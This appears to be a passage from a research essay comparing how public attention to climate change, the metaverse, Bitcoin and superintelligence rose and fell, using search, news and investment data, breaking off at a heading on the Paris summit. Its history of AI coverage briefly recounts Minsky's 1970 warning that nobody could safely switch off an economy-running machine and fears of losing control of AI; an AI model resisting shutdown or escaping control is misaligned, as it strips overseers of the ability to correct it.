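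The IPCC, founded in 1988, has had a less regular effect on the news. Its first report, in 1990, got hardly any newspaper coverage. The second, in 1995, made front pages in many countries because the panel concluded for the first time that humans were probably causing part of the warming. The third, in 2001, drew modest attention. But even a report that got little coverage gave journalists and officials an agreed account of the science to use when the subject next came up.

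They also needed reporters who would recognise a story. In 1981 Walter Sullivan, a veteran *New York Times* science writer, persuaded his editors to feature Hansen's research, and the greenhouse effect made the front page for the first time. Covering Climate Now's *A burning house a quiet media a silenced majority* describes a retreat from climate coverage in 2026, but names the *New York Times*, *The Guardian*, the Associated Press and Bloomberg Green among the outlets that still cover the subject robustly. If interest revives, these newsrooms will have existing coverage to build on.

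Environmental groups had known about global warming since the early 1970s and mostly ignored it, because it was hard to mobilise people about something so remote. After 1988, Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and others made it a priority. Gore's film later added to their numbers by turning surprisingly many viewers into long-term activists, though it did little to change American opinion as a whole. The disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) had reached about a tenth of American adults and generated ten times as much coverage as the IPCC's 2001 report. It made viewers slightly more willing to support action but, like *The Day After* two decades earlier, did not measurably change wider public opinion.

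Schmidt and colleagues analysed climate coverage in Australia, Germany and India over time and found that UN conferences affected it in all three countries, while extreme weather affected it only in Germany. The European Journalism Observatory's *Climate Change Coverage*, a summary of the team's research, concludes that politics drives coverage more than weather or scientific findings do. Disasters can still matter, as the drought of 1988 and Hurricane Katrina clearly did. But a flood becomes a climate story only if somebody connects it to climate change, and campaigners, scientists and specialist reporters are the most likely to do so.

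### The political split

The politics that kept climate change in the news also divided the public, especially in the United States. In 1989 large oil and car companies and other industries set up the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars over the next decade opposing action on global warming. Political polarisation over the environment rose sharply around 1992. In the months around Kyoto, when coverage was heaviest, average opinion barely moved because strong Democrats and strong Republicans were moving apart.

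News organisations made the division more visible. Citing their earlier research, Boykoff and Boykoff report that 52.7 percent of articles in leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Nearly all climate scientists held the first view. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Competing Media Stories and U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change* reports that CNN programmes in 2006 and 2007 often alternated hourly between presenting climate change as a tragedy and as a hoax. By 2009 CNN preferred to present both positions in the same programme, set against each other.

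Conflict of this kind probably increased the amount of coverage. In Australia, which exports a great deal of coal, two political camps fought over climate policy through several elections, and newspapers gave the subject more space than those of any other country Schmidt and colleagues studied. German governments accepted early on that emissions had to be cut, industry mostly went along, and German newspapers gave the subject less than a third as much space as Australian ones. Among ten rich countries, differences in carbon emissions per dollar of economic output accounted for 38 percent of the variation in coverage. With so few countries that is only suggestive, and Britain had far more coverage than the pattern predicts. Exposure to climate damage explained less, and among countries with targets under the Kyoto treaty, the most vulnerable had less coverage than the others.

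Attention to a partisan issue depends on what the parties choose to fight about. In January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office promising to leave the Paris climate agreement and wildfires burned through Los Angeles, North American coverage of climate change rose 74 percent in a month. By December 2025, it had fallen to its lowest level in almost eight years. Trump had called climate change a "con job", and many of his opponents were occupied with other things.

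## Bitcoin and the metaverse, 2017 to 2026

The metaverse is a proposed network of virtual worlds in which people would meet, work and shop, often through a headset. Public interest in it rose and collapsed within about two years, and sceptics often say that superintelligence is the next metaverse. Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009 that no bank or government issues, is a useful second comparison because the public has lost interest in it and returned to it several times.

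### Facebook's change of name

The word "metaverse" comes from science fiction and dates from 1992. According to Google Trends figures given by Verdict, a business technology site, worldwide searches for it stayed at about 1 until April 2021, rose briefly to 8 that month, and reached 100 in October, when Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook "Meta" and staked the company on the idea. By July 2022 they had fallen to 19, so 18 percent of the rise remained after nine months. Fast Company Middle East's *Is the metaverse already dead?* later reported that searches had dropped back to roughly where they began.

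According to MakeUseOf, searches for the metaverse were already growing rapidly before Zuckerberg's announcement and began to decline shortly after it. COINTURK NEWS, a cryptocurrency site, puts the peak in the first week of January 2022. Weekly and monthly graphs can differ in this way, as can two samples of Google's search data. On either date, most of the interest had gone by the summer of 2022.

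Other companies quickly took up the word. MediaPost's *Wall Street Turns Meta Street* reports that it came up in 7 American companies' earnings calls with investors in the last quarter of 2020, 50 in the third quarter of 2021 and 119 in the fourth. Companies dropped it almost as quickly. The Star's *Chief metaverse officers are out. AI is in* (2024) cites a Bloomberg count of S&P 500 companies' calls, in which speakers said "metaverse" 63 times in the first quarter of 2022 and twice in the last quarter of 2023. Investment in metaverse companies fell by 87 percent in 2023, to about $530 million, according to S&P Global's *Venture capital funding for metaverse dries up* (2024).

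Business Insider's *The Metaverse, Zuckerberg’s Tech Obsession, Is Officially Dead. ChatGPT Killed It* attributes the metaverse's decline to generative AI. That explanation fits investment better than public interest. Axios (2023) found that between the first eleven weeks of 2022 and the same period in 2023, funding for metaverse and related companies fell from nearly $2 billion to $587 million, while funding for generative AI rose from $613 million to $2.3 billion. But searches for "metaverse" had already fallen by four-fifths from their peak by July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

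News coverage of the metaverse lasted longer than searches for it. The GDELT Project's *The "Metaverse" Is Still Getting Attention On The News* found that online coverage held steady while companies were abandoning the idea, although Bloomberg and Fox Business had largely stopped covering it. An article about a company closing its metaverse division still mentions the metaverse, so a failure can keep the number of articles high for a while.

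### The price of virtual land

Zuckerberg's promotion coincided with a cryptocurrency boom, and some of the interest in the metaverse came from people hoping to get rich. *Anatomy of a Digital Bubble* (Kawai, Soska and colleagues, 2025) covers Decentraland, a virtual world where users buy and sell plots of land. The median plot sold for less than $1,000 in 2020 and about $15,000 in the last quarter of 2021. Half a year later the median had fallen to $5,000, and by early 2025 plots cost about $200.

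While land was cheap, plots near the most desirable places sold for more, as they would in a real city. During the boom, location had almost no effect on prices, which suggests that buyers wanted to resell the land rather than build on it. The number of Reddit posts about the metaverse and related investments closely tracked the volume of land sales. Early owners made an average of more than $10,000 per plot, while people who arrived during the boom typically made nothing or lost around $1,000.

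### What Meta spent

Reality Labs is the Meta division responsible for headsets and virtual worlds. Fortune (2026) puts its losses at about $80 billion between late 2020, when Meta began reporting them separately, and the spring of 2026. It lost $19.2 billion in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*. In January 2026 Meta laid off about a tenth of the division's staff and closed three virtual reality studios as it moved resources to AI.

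Meta's metaverse project has shrunk but still exists. Yang (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of Meta's latest results, reports that Reality Labs took in $443 million between July and September 2026 and lost $4.13 billion. Meta expects the division to lose $18 to $19 billion in 2026, which would bring its total losses to roughly $95 billion by the end of the year. It expects a further loss of about $15 billion in 2027. Some of the division's spending now goes into smart glasses with AI features, which have little to do with virtual worlds.

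Heavy investment is poor evidence that the public will stay interested. Meta could afford to keep losing billions on the metaverse for years after most people had stopped looking it up, because advertising on Facebook and Instagram covered the losses.

### Bitcoin's search peaks

Bitcoin had no prominent promoter like Zuckerberg, but anyone could check its price. In November 2017, as the price soared, *People Are Now Searching for How to Buy Bitcoin* (Meyer, 2017) reported that more people were searching for "buy bitcoin" than for "buy gold". By the following February, searches had fallen sharply along with the price, according to *Searches for Bitcoin have tumbled just as dramatically as its price* (investingLive, 2018).

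*Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* (Zatwarnicki, Stolarski and Lewoniewski, 2026) has the most complete figures. It combines Google Trends downloads covering short periods into one daily index from 2015 to 2026, and compares that index with visits to Wikipedia's English article on Bitcoin. It divides the years at Bitcoin's "halvings", when the software halves the supply of new coins, about every four years. The peaks below are seven-day medians, which filter out brief spikes. The starting levels are calculated from the paper's ratio of each peak to the level on the preceding halving day.

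| | 2016–2020 | 2020–2024 | Since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google index at the start | about 2.4 | about 14.5 | about 21.7 |
| Google index at its peak | 62 (December 2017) | 48 (May 2021) | 39 (November 2024) |
| Daily Wikipedia views at the start | about 9,600 | about 9,000 | about 8,100 |
| Daily Wikipedia views at their peak | 231,000 | 38,000 | 13,000 |
| Highest value of all cryptocurrencies | $0.69 trillion | $2.90 trillion | $4.22 trillion |

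Each peak in public attention was lower than the last, even though cryptocurrencies were worth six times as much in 2025 as at the height of the first craze. By May 2020, between peaks, Google searches had retained about 20 percent of their 2017 rise, whereas Wikipedia views had retained none of theirs. A likely explanation is that people look up what Bitcoin is once but check its price for years. The Google baselines are probably too high, because halvings make news in Bitcoin circles and the 2024 one followed a rally. However, neither effect is likely to account for a sixfold difference in the baselines between 2016 and 2020.

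Zatwarnicki and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the shrinking peaks. Large institutions may do more of the trading and not need Wikipedia, people may take their questions to social media and AI assistants, and the public may already know roughly what Bitcoin is. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations. Their work also shows that search data can be unreliable. In September 2019 the Google index for Bitcoin rose eightfold for four weeks, to what would have been its highest peak of the decade, with no matching change in prices or Wikipedia views. The researchers treated the rise as a probable error and removed it.

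### Searches follow price swings

A rise in Bitcoin's price could draw attention, or attention could bring in buyers who push up the price. *What Are the Main Drivers of the Bitcoin Price?* (Kristoufek, 2015) found that the price led searches for Bitcoin until mid-2012. After that, neither clearly led for long, though searches led the price for several months in early 2013.

Aslanidis, Bariviera and López (2021), in *The link between Bitcoin and Google Trends attention*, measured how much recent Google searches for Bitcoin help to predict its price movements, and how much recent price movements help to predict searches. Searches and returns (the daily rise or fall in price) helped to predict each other about equally. But volatility (the size of the price swings) provided about twice as much information about later searches as searches did about later volatility. They found no link before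 mid-2016, perhaps because too few people had heard of Bitcoin.

Public attention to bitcoin seems to depend more on the size of a price swing than on its direction. In data from 2017 and 2018, *Social media and bitcoin metrics* found that daily changes in Google searches had a correlation of 0.54 with changes in the number of bitcoins changing hands, but of only −0.04 with changes in the price. Since the 2024 halving, searches peaked on 6 February 2026, during a sharp fall in the price.

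This helps to explain why Bitcoin searches peaked before the market did, by 172 days in 2021 and by 329 days after the 2024 halving, when the market reached its high in October 2025. People seem to respond to sudden or unprecedented price changes, such as the crash of May 2021 or the approach to $100,000 in late 2024, rather than to the price level itself. A slower climb to a higher price seems to draw less attention. The weekly data offer weak support for the idea that searches follow price movements. Changes in Bitcoin searches had a correlation of 0.18 with the market's movement the week before and 0.07 with its movement the week after.

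In early December 2026 one bitcoin cost about $45,000, according to CoinGecko's *Bitcoin Price*, less than half the $100,000 it had first passed two years earlier. People still looked up the price during a sell-off on 20 November, when "bitcoin price" drew about 2,000 American searches, according to EconoTimes' *Google searches track bitcoin and property as Hacker News favors AI* (2026). JPMorgan Chase, a bank whose customer data hackers had reportedly leaked, drew more than 10,000.

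### Searches for AI and for Bitcoin

In June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, searches for "AI" were at 89 on a scale where Bitcoin's 2017 peak was 100. At the time, AI looked like a craze of about the same size, and anyone who remembered Bitcoin's collapse in 2018 could reasonably have expected the same to happen to AI.

A year later, some market watchers thought the collapse had begun. CoinDesk's *AI-Related Coins Slide as Google Search Shows Peak Retail Investor Interest* (2024) noted that spikes in searches for cryptocurrency had tended to come at market tops, and suggested that searches for AI might have peaked too. That looks premature, since Google's review of 2025 described growth in searches beginning with "can AI", such as "can ai create a video for me", and in questions about how to do things with AI.

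Searches for Bitcoin have not come close to their 2017 record. In the index that Zatwarnicki and colleagues built, the 2021 peak was 77% of the 2017 peak and the 2024 peak was 63%. Searches for AI would have beaten both figures if they had stayed at their June 2023 level. The comparison is rough, because the AI figure is for the word "AI" and the Bitcoin figures are for a topic that Google's software identifies. It also covers interest in AI generally, including searches such as whether AI can make a video, and most people making those searches are not looking for information about superintelligence.

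Those searches come from people who have a use for the product. The metaverse never had such users on a comparable scale. Meta's virtual world had about 300,000 monthly users in February 2022, and the number then fell, while Meta's other apps have more than 3.5 billion daily users. Bitcoin is somewhere in between. Few people use it for everyday purchases, but Kawai and colleagues cite a survey in which 17 percent of Americans had owned cryptocurrency at some time, and owners have a reason to look up the price even in a quiet year.

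### Superintelligence as the next metaverse

The resemblance is easiest to see at Meta. In 2025 the company gathered its AI teams under the new name Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Zuckerberg told investors that the labs were "off to a great start" (Meta, 2025). A year later, he promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" (Meta, 2026). Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings* described spending heavily on big ideas with a hypothetical return as a familiar strategy for the company, and gave the metaverse as its example.

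Meta expects capital spending of $135 to $145 billion in 2026, more than Reality Labs has lost in its history. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that this spending nearly doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* says that Reality Labs left investors doubting Meta's judgement about AI. Its analyst was less worried, because AI was already helping Meta to target advertisements and charge more for them. That is a fair defence of the spending, but Meta could earn the money back through better advertising without building superintelligence.

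The claim that "superintelligence" is a fad is somewhat plausible if it means the corporate slogan. Executives dropped "metaverse" within two years, and they could drop "superintelligence" as quickly if investors tired of it. The claim is much less plausible for AI itself, which is already in wide use.

Wide use may not keep people curious about superintelligence. Peaks in views of Bitcoin's Wikipedia article shrank by 94 percent between 2017 and 2024 while Bitcoin's market grew, perhaps partly because people had become familiar with the currency. People who use AI every day may likewise stop wondering where it is heading. A crash in AI shares would probably bring a burst of searches, as Bitcoin's crashes have, but mostly from people who want to know about their savings.

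Superintelligence differs most clearly from the metaverse in who talks about it. Nearly everyone who promoted the metaverse hoped to sell something, and they had no reason to continue when sales disappointed. Some of the most persistent talk about superintelligence comes from people who want to prevent it. Even if Zuckerberg stopped using the word, they would still have reason to use it as long as some company was trying to build superintelligence.

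## AI and superintelligence in the news, 1956 to 2021

Artificial intelligence got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and newspapers were soon reporting on machines that could think. Over the next half century, the press repeatedly grew excited about AI and then lost interest. Superintelligence came up only occasionally until 2014, when it got its own wave of attention.

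### Electronic brains, 1958 to 1970

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a room-sized machine that learned to sort images from people's corrections. According to The Conversation, a brief story deep inside the *New York Times* cited the US Navy as saying the perceptron would lead to machines that could walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious. On 13 July the newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The machine had 400 light sensors. In film from the mid-1960s, it misclassifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair.

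Twelve years later, *Life*, one of the most widely read magazines in America, printed a much bolder forecast. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) described a robot on wheels that could push a ramp up to a platform, roll up it and knock off a block. It quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as predicting that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years and would teach itself to genius level a few months later. Minsky warned that computers might design better computers in a spiral that got out of control, and said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He also warned that nobody could safely switch off a machine that ran the economy.

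Readers of *Life* therefore saw much of the case for fearing superintelligence 44 years before Bostrom's book, but the article was unreliable. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced old AI forecasts to their sources, reports that Minsky denied making the three-to-eight-year prediction and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's creators, said the team had never demonstrated it to Darrach, because they were changing computers at the time. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

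The forecast was also bolder than most experts' views. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years and 42 percent thought they would take more than 50. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed such machines as a medium-term possibility, so journalists had few people to quote on the subject.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

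The idea of runaway self-improvement by machines was already in print when *Life* took it up. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Turing, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

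Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that writers who quote the passage usually drop this condition. They also leave out Good's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, and it led him to think that networks of artificial neurons were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine.

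Good's paper drew little public notice. It appeared in a technical publication and described something that might happen years later, so newspapers had no event to report. Good later hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the matter within a decade, but they did not, according to the Alignment Forum's *History of AI Risk Thought*. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, but by 1970 he expected the machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

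The earliest use of "superintelligence" that Nerlich found in English-language news was in a 1977 review of a science fiction novel. A 1981 article announced a "coming debate" about creating superintelligence, but said people would have to decide "decades or centuries from now".

### The expert-systems boom

AI got far more attention in the boom of the 1980s because companies wanted expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the most famous one, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into lists of parts. It started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that this and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. One founder remembered about one new expert-systems company forming each week. Japan announced a project to build intelligent computers, and in 1983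 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a large programme too. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was about useful, narrow programs and not about machines as intelligent as people.

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference discussion in which some researchers expected trouble for the field. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which companies and governments abandoned AI within five years and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. Some people already called this the "AI Winter", though he thought it unlikely. His colleague Roger Schank considered the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried more about large companies, whose executives would complain to senior officials when their new AI departments disappointed them.

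Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, told the same audience that the public's fears of AI were as exaggerated as its hopes. He had just spent several days discussing AI with people from many walks of life. He listed fears of surveillance, of losing one's job to a machine, and of becoming a cog in a faceless system, but did not mention extinction.

Much of McDermott's worst case came true. Companies found that programs meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff for this work. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. In Google's collection of scanned books, mentions of AI peaked in the 1980s, and by 2010 they were less than a third as common and still falling. Less than a third of the rise therefore remained, even assuming that books had never mentioned AI before the boom.

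Some of that decline was only a change of name, which McDermott had also included in his worst case. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that companies relabelled rule-based programs as "business logic" and that researchers who worked on neural networks usually called their field machine learning. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 but had fully recovered by the early 2010s, while the books still showed a decline.

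Press interest can also rise or fall independently of research. The Conversation dates a first AI winter to 1974, but the historian Thomas Haigh argues that it never happened, since membership of the main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Haigh's figures are good evidence that the field was healthy, but they don't show whether newspaper readers were still interested in it.

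### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) contains the longest careful count of AI in the news. It covers every article the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million. Fast and Horvitz split the articles into paragraphs and kept the more than 8,000 that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

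Three paid online workers then read each paragraph. They rated its relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, and ticked any specific hopes or fears it expressed, such as better healthcare or humans losing control. Fast and Horvitz discarded paragraphs with an average relevance of 3 or less. They then calculated the share of the newspaper's articles each year that contained at least one remaining paragraph. This avoids two of the problems with raw counts, which can include irrelevant articles and change with the number of articles published.

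By this measure, coverage of AI fell from 1987, when the winter began, to its lowest point in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz note that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, but they do not claim to know what caused it. At the meeting, computer scientists had debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control over computers. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had co-chaired the study behind the meeting. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones.

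The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. The terms that the newspaper's indexers attached to AI articles also changed. "Space weapons" stood out in the late 1980s, "chess" in the late 1990s, "nanotechnology" in the early 2000s, when Joy was warning about AI and nanotechnology, and "doomsday" after 2010.

The trend rests on few cases. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in the whole period, or about eight a year. Because such mentions were rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers had ticked it. They tested this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, by checking the paragraphs themselves:

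| Workers who had to agree | Ticked paragraphs that really expressed the fear | Genuine cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 18% |

If the rule worked equally well for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. Those mistakes could produce a threefold rise only if workers made many more of them with recent articles than with old ones, which could happen if, for example, films had made workers quicker to see a takeover in an ambiguous paragraph.

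Fast and Horvitz also checked whether the pattern held outside one newspaper. They trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The program was right about 80 percent of the time in a sample of 100 posts that they checked, and the trend on Reddit resembled the one in the *Times*. Reddit users are not typical of the public, but newspaper editors don't select their posts.

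For 1956 to 1986, only short summaries of articles were available. Fast and Horvitz found 247 summaries that mentioned robots and 40 that mentioned AI. The first mention of AI was in 1977, so a search for the term missed the perceptron stories of 1958. This suggests that the press was interested in thinking machines long before it called them AI.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Coverage of AI had been rising for more than four years when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue goals harmful to them, and that people might have only one chance to get its design right. The book was long and difficult, but Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. The physicist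 Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 Bill Gates told Reddit users that he was concerned about superintelligence and didn't understand why some people were not.

None of the three was an AI researcher, and nothing had gone wrong with an AI system. The news was that famous people were afraid, much as coverage of the grey goo scare had focused on the Prince of Wales. The story was easy to report but hard to sustain, since a second warning from Hawking was less newsworthy than the first.

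AI researchers became part of the coverage that same January, when the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Thousands of people eventually signed it, including leading AI researchers as well as Hawking and Musk. The letter was milder than the headlines about it. It said AI could bring great benefits and called for research to make it reliable and ensure it did what people wanted. It did not predict extinction or ask anyone to stop building AI.

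Use of the word "superintelligence" in the news rose far less in the first wave, around 2014, than around 2022, and the 2020 film drew more Google searches than Bostrom's book ever had. Nerlich describes these trends without giving counts, so we cannot calculate what share of the rise lasted.

Polls from the time show some worry. Fast and Horvitz cite a British Science Association poll in which one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. The poll asked about the threat directly, so it measured concern rather than how much the issue was on people's minds. According to Fast and Horvitz, such polls were recent and nobody had repeated them over time, so they cannot show how much of the worry was new. Fast and Horvitz's own count stops in May 2016, so it covers the wave but not what followed.

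### Grants, institutes and OpenAI

The funding and the research organisations outlasted the news coverage. Days after the open letter, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and in July 2015 the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects. The University of Cambridge announced a £10 million centre on the future of intelligence that December, and the University of California, Berkeley, opened a centre for research on controlling AI in 2016. Muehlhauser's study of old forecasts was part of an investigation by the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, into the risks of advanced AI.

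The most important of the new organisations was OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others founded in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Ten months earlier, Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had recommended Bostrom's book. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to build advanced AI and have it benefit everyone rather than only its owners. Alarm about superintelligence had therefore helped create another well-funded group trying to develop it.

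Some of the AI research and institutions that existed in 2016 did not come from the wave of public attention to superintelligence. Bostrom had founded his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and other researchers had worked on the dangers of superintelligence since about 2000. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes most thinking before then as extremely speculative. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) began in late 2014, but it grew out of the 2009 Asilomar meeting rather than Bostrom's book.

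According to *How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, from AI100's 2021 report, members of the US Congress mentioned AI more than ten times as often in the 2017–18 session as in earlier ones, and web searches for "machine learning" had roughly doubled since 2016. But people had started to move beyond "Terminator and robot overlord fears", and many now worried more about discrimination, inequality, lost jobs and surveillance. In the summer of 2020, after protests against police racism, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced some kind of pause on facial recognition technology.

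The panel cites no poll that tracked the two kinds of fear over time. Still, its account fits Hilgartner and Bosk's model, in which social problems compete for limited public attention. It also resembles what happened with nanotechnology, where concern shifted from grey goo to ordinary particles. Biased software and facial recognition already existed and had identifiable victims, which gave them an advantage over superintelligence.

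### A fad or a preparation

A sceptic in 2021 could have made a good case that fear of superintelligence had been a fad. A few famous men had made alarming claims over about six months, the press had moved on to other problems with AI, and no government had passed a law about superintelligence. The earlier booms seemed to support this view, since experts in the 1960s had wrongly predicted human-level machines.

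Those booms were a poor guide to attention to superintelligence, however. Interest in expert systems collapsed because they disappointed the customers who bought them. Customers had no comparable experience with superintelligence, and the warnings of 2014 included no date that had passed by 2021. AI also improved quickly from 2014 to 2021, so the fall in attention was not a response to failure.

The main evidence that the wave prepared later ones is the people and organisations it left behind. As with the atomic scientists' campaign of the 1940s, a short period of publicity brought funding for a small profession whose members kept working when few people were listening. In Hilgartner and Bosk's terms, superintelligence had moved up to the middle tier of problems, which specialists keep alive. A journalist looking for an expert on the subject would have struggled to find one in 1985 but could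 call several universities by 2021.

OpenAI is the most direct link between the first wave of attention and the next, because it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its founders might never have started it without the fears of 2014 and 2015. But other companies could have built a popular chatbot, and Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on, in 2017. The first wave therefore probably affected when the next one came and who was ready to speak during it, more than whether it came.

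## ChatGPT and the extinction warnings, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In May 2023 the company's chief executive signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and in November 2023 governments met in England to discuss the danger. Attention to superintelligence rose well above its 2014 level. It seems to have fallen during 2024, although AI itself stayed in the news.

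### The rise in coverage

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. Their sample covers the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They write in the abstract that media attention rose tenfold, but their monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold.

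Even that may be too high. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, which would mean that Fox's coverage of AI grew roughly a hundredfold while BuzzFeed's tripled. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, though they doubt that this affected the results much.

Researchers used a program to label 49,120 sentences from journalists' articles about AI with "semantic frames", which are standard descriptions of situations. The verb "warn", for example, indicates a frame with a speaker and a topic. Between the two periods studied, the share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings became three times as common relative to other frames. Two of the researchers also read 400 danger-related sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a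 third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones.

Much of the new alarm concerned fraud, cheating at school and other misuse of particular tools. The share of sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled. But the share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks and sometimes for superintelligence, stayed at about 1.9 percent. Because there were so many more articles, the number that mentioned AGI still grew from 15 to 100, which made someone who read the news in general nearly seven times as likely as before to come across the idea.

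The sample ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it misses almost all the coverage of that statement. Its starting point is also debatable, because Ryazanov and his co-authors describe coverage before ChatGPT as already historically high, while Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype?* that it had been falling since a peak in 2019. They counted articles with AI as a main subject in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024, and found minimal coverage until 2015 and a surge in 2023. Comparing 2023 with the months just before it therefore exaggerates the long-term rise.

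Opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers also focused more on near-term dangers. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023, and found 74 that were really about AI. Of these, 31 focused on short-term risks, such as police use of unreliable facial recognition, 11 focused on hypothetical or existential risks, and the rest did not make risk a central argument. Pieces about short-term risk increased most after ChatGPT's release.

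Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the eleven pieces on long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four, while politicians and the computer scientists wrote none. With so few writers, the Swedish debate about extinction could have ended if two or three had lost interest. A researcher on the study had co-written a piece in the sample whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", but a colleague classified it.

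### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the mild open letter of 2015, published a much more demanding one, calling for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but the frontier labs did not pause. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of superintelligence for two decades, argued in *Time* that a six-month pause was too little. He wanted governments to shut down the largest training projects and to be willing to bomb data centres that broke the rules.

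In early May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Journalists could dismiss Hawking and Musk as outsiders when they warned about AI in 2014, but not Hinton, who had helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was short enough for any news report to quote in full. It proposed no remedy, which probably made it easier for the heads of the labs to sign.

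The June 2023 cover of *Time* read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on how to assess such risks, notes that the subject had also reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. One of the opening sessions was about losing control of AI. These months fit the second stage of Downs's cycle, in which people are alarmed by a problem and confident that it can be solved.

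### From Bletchley to Paris

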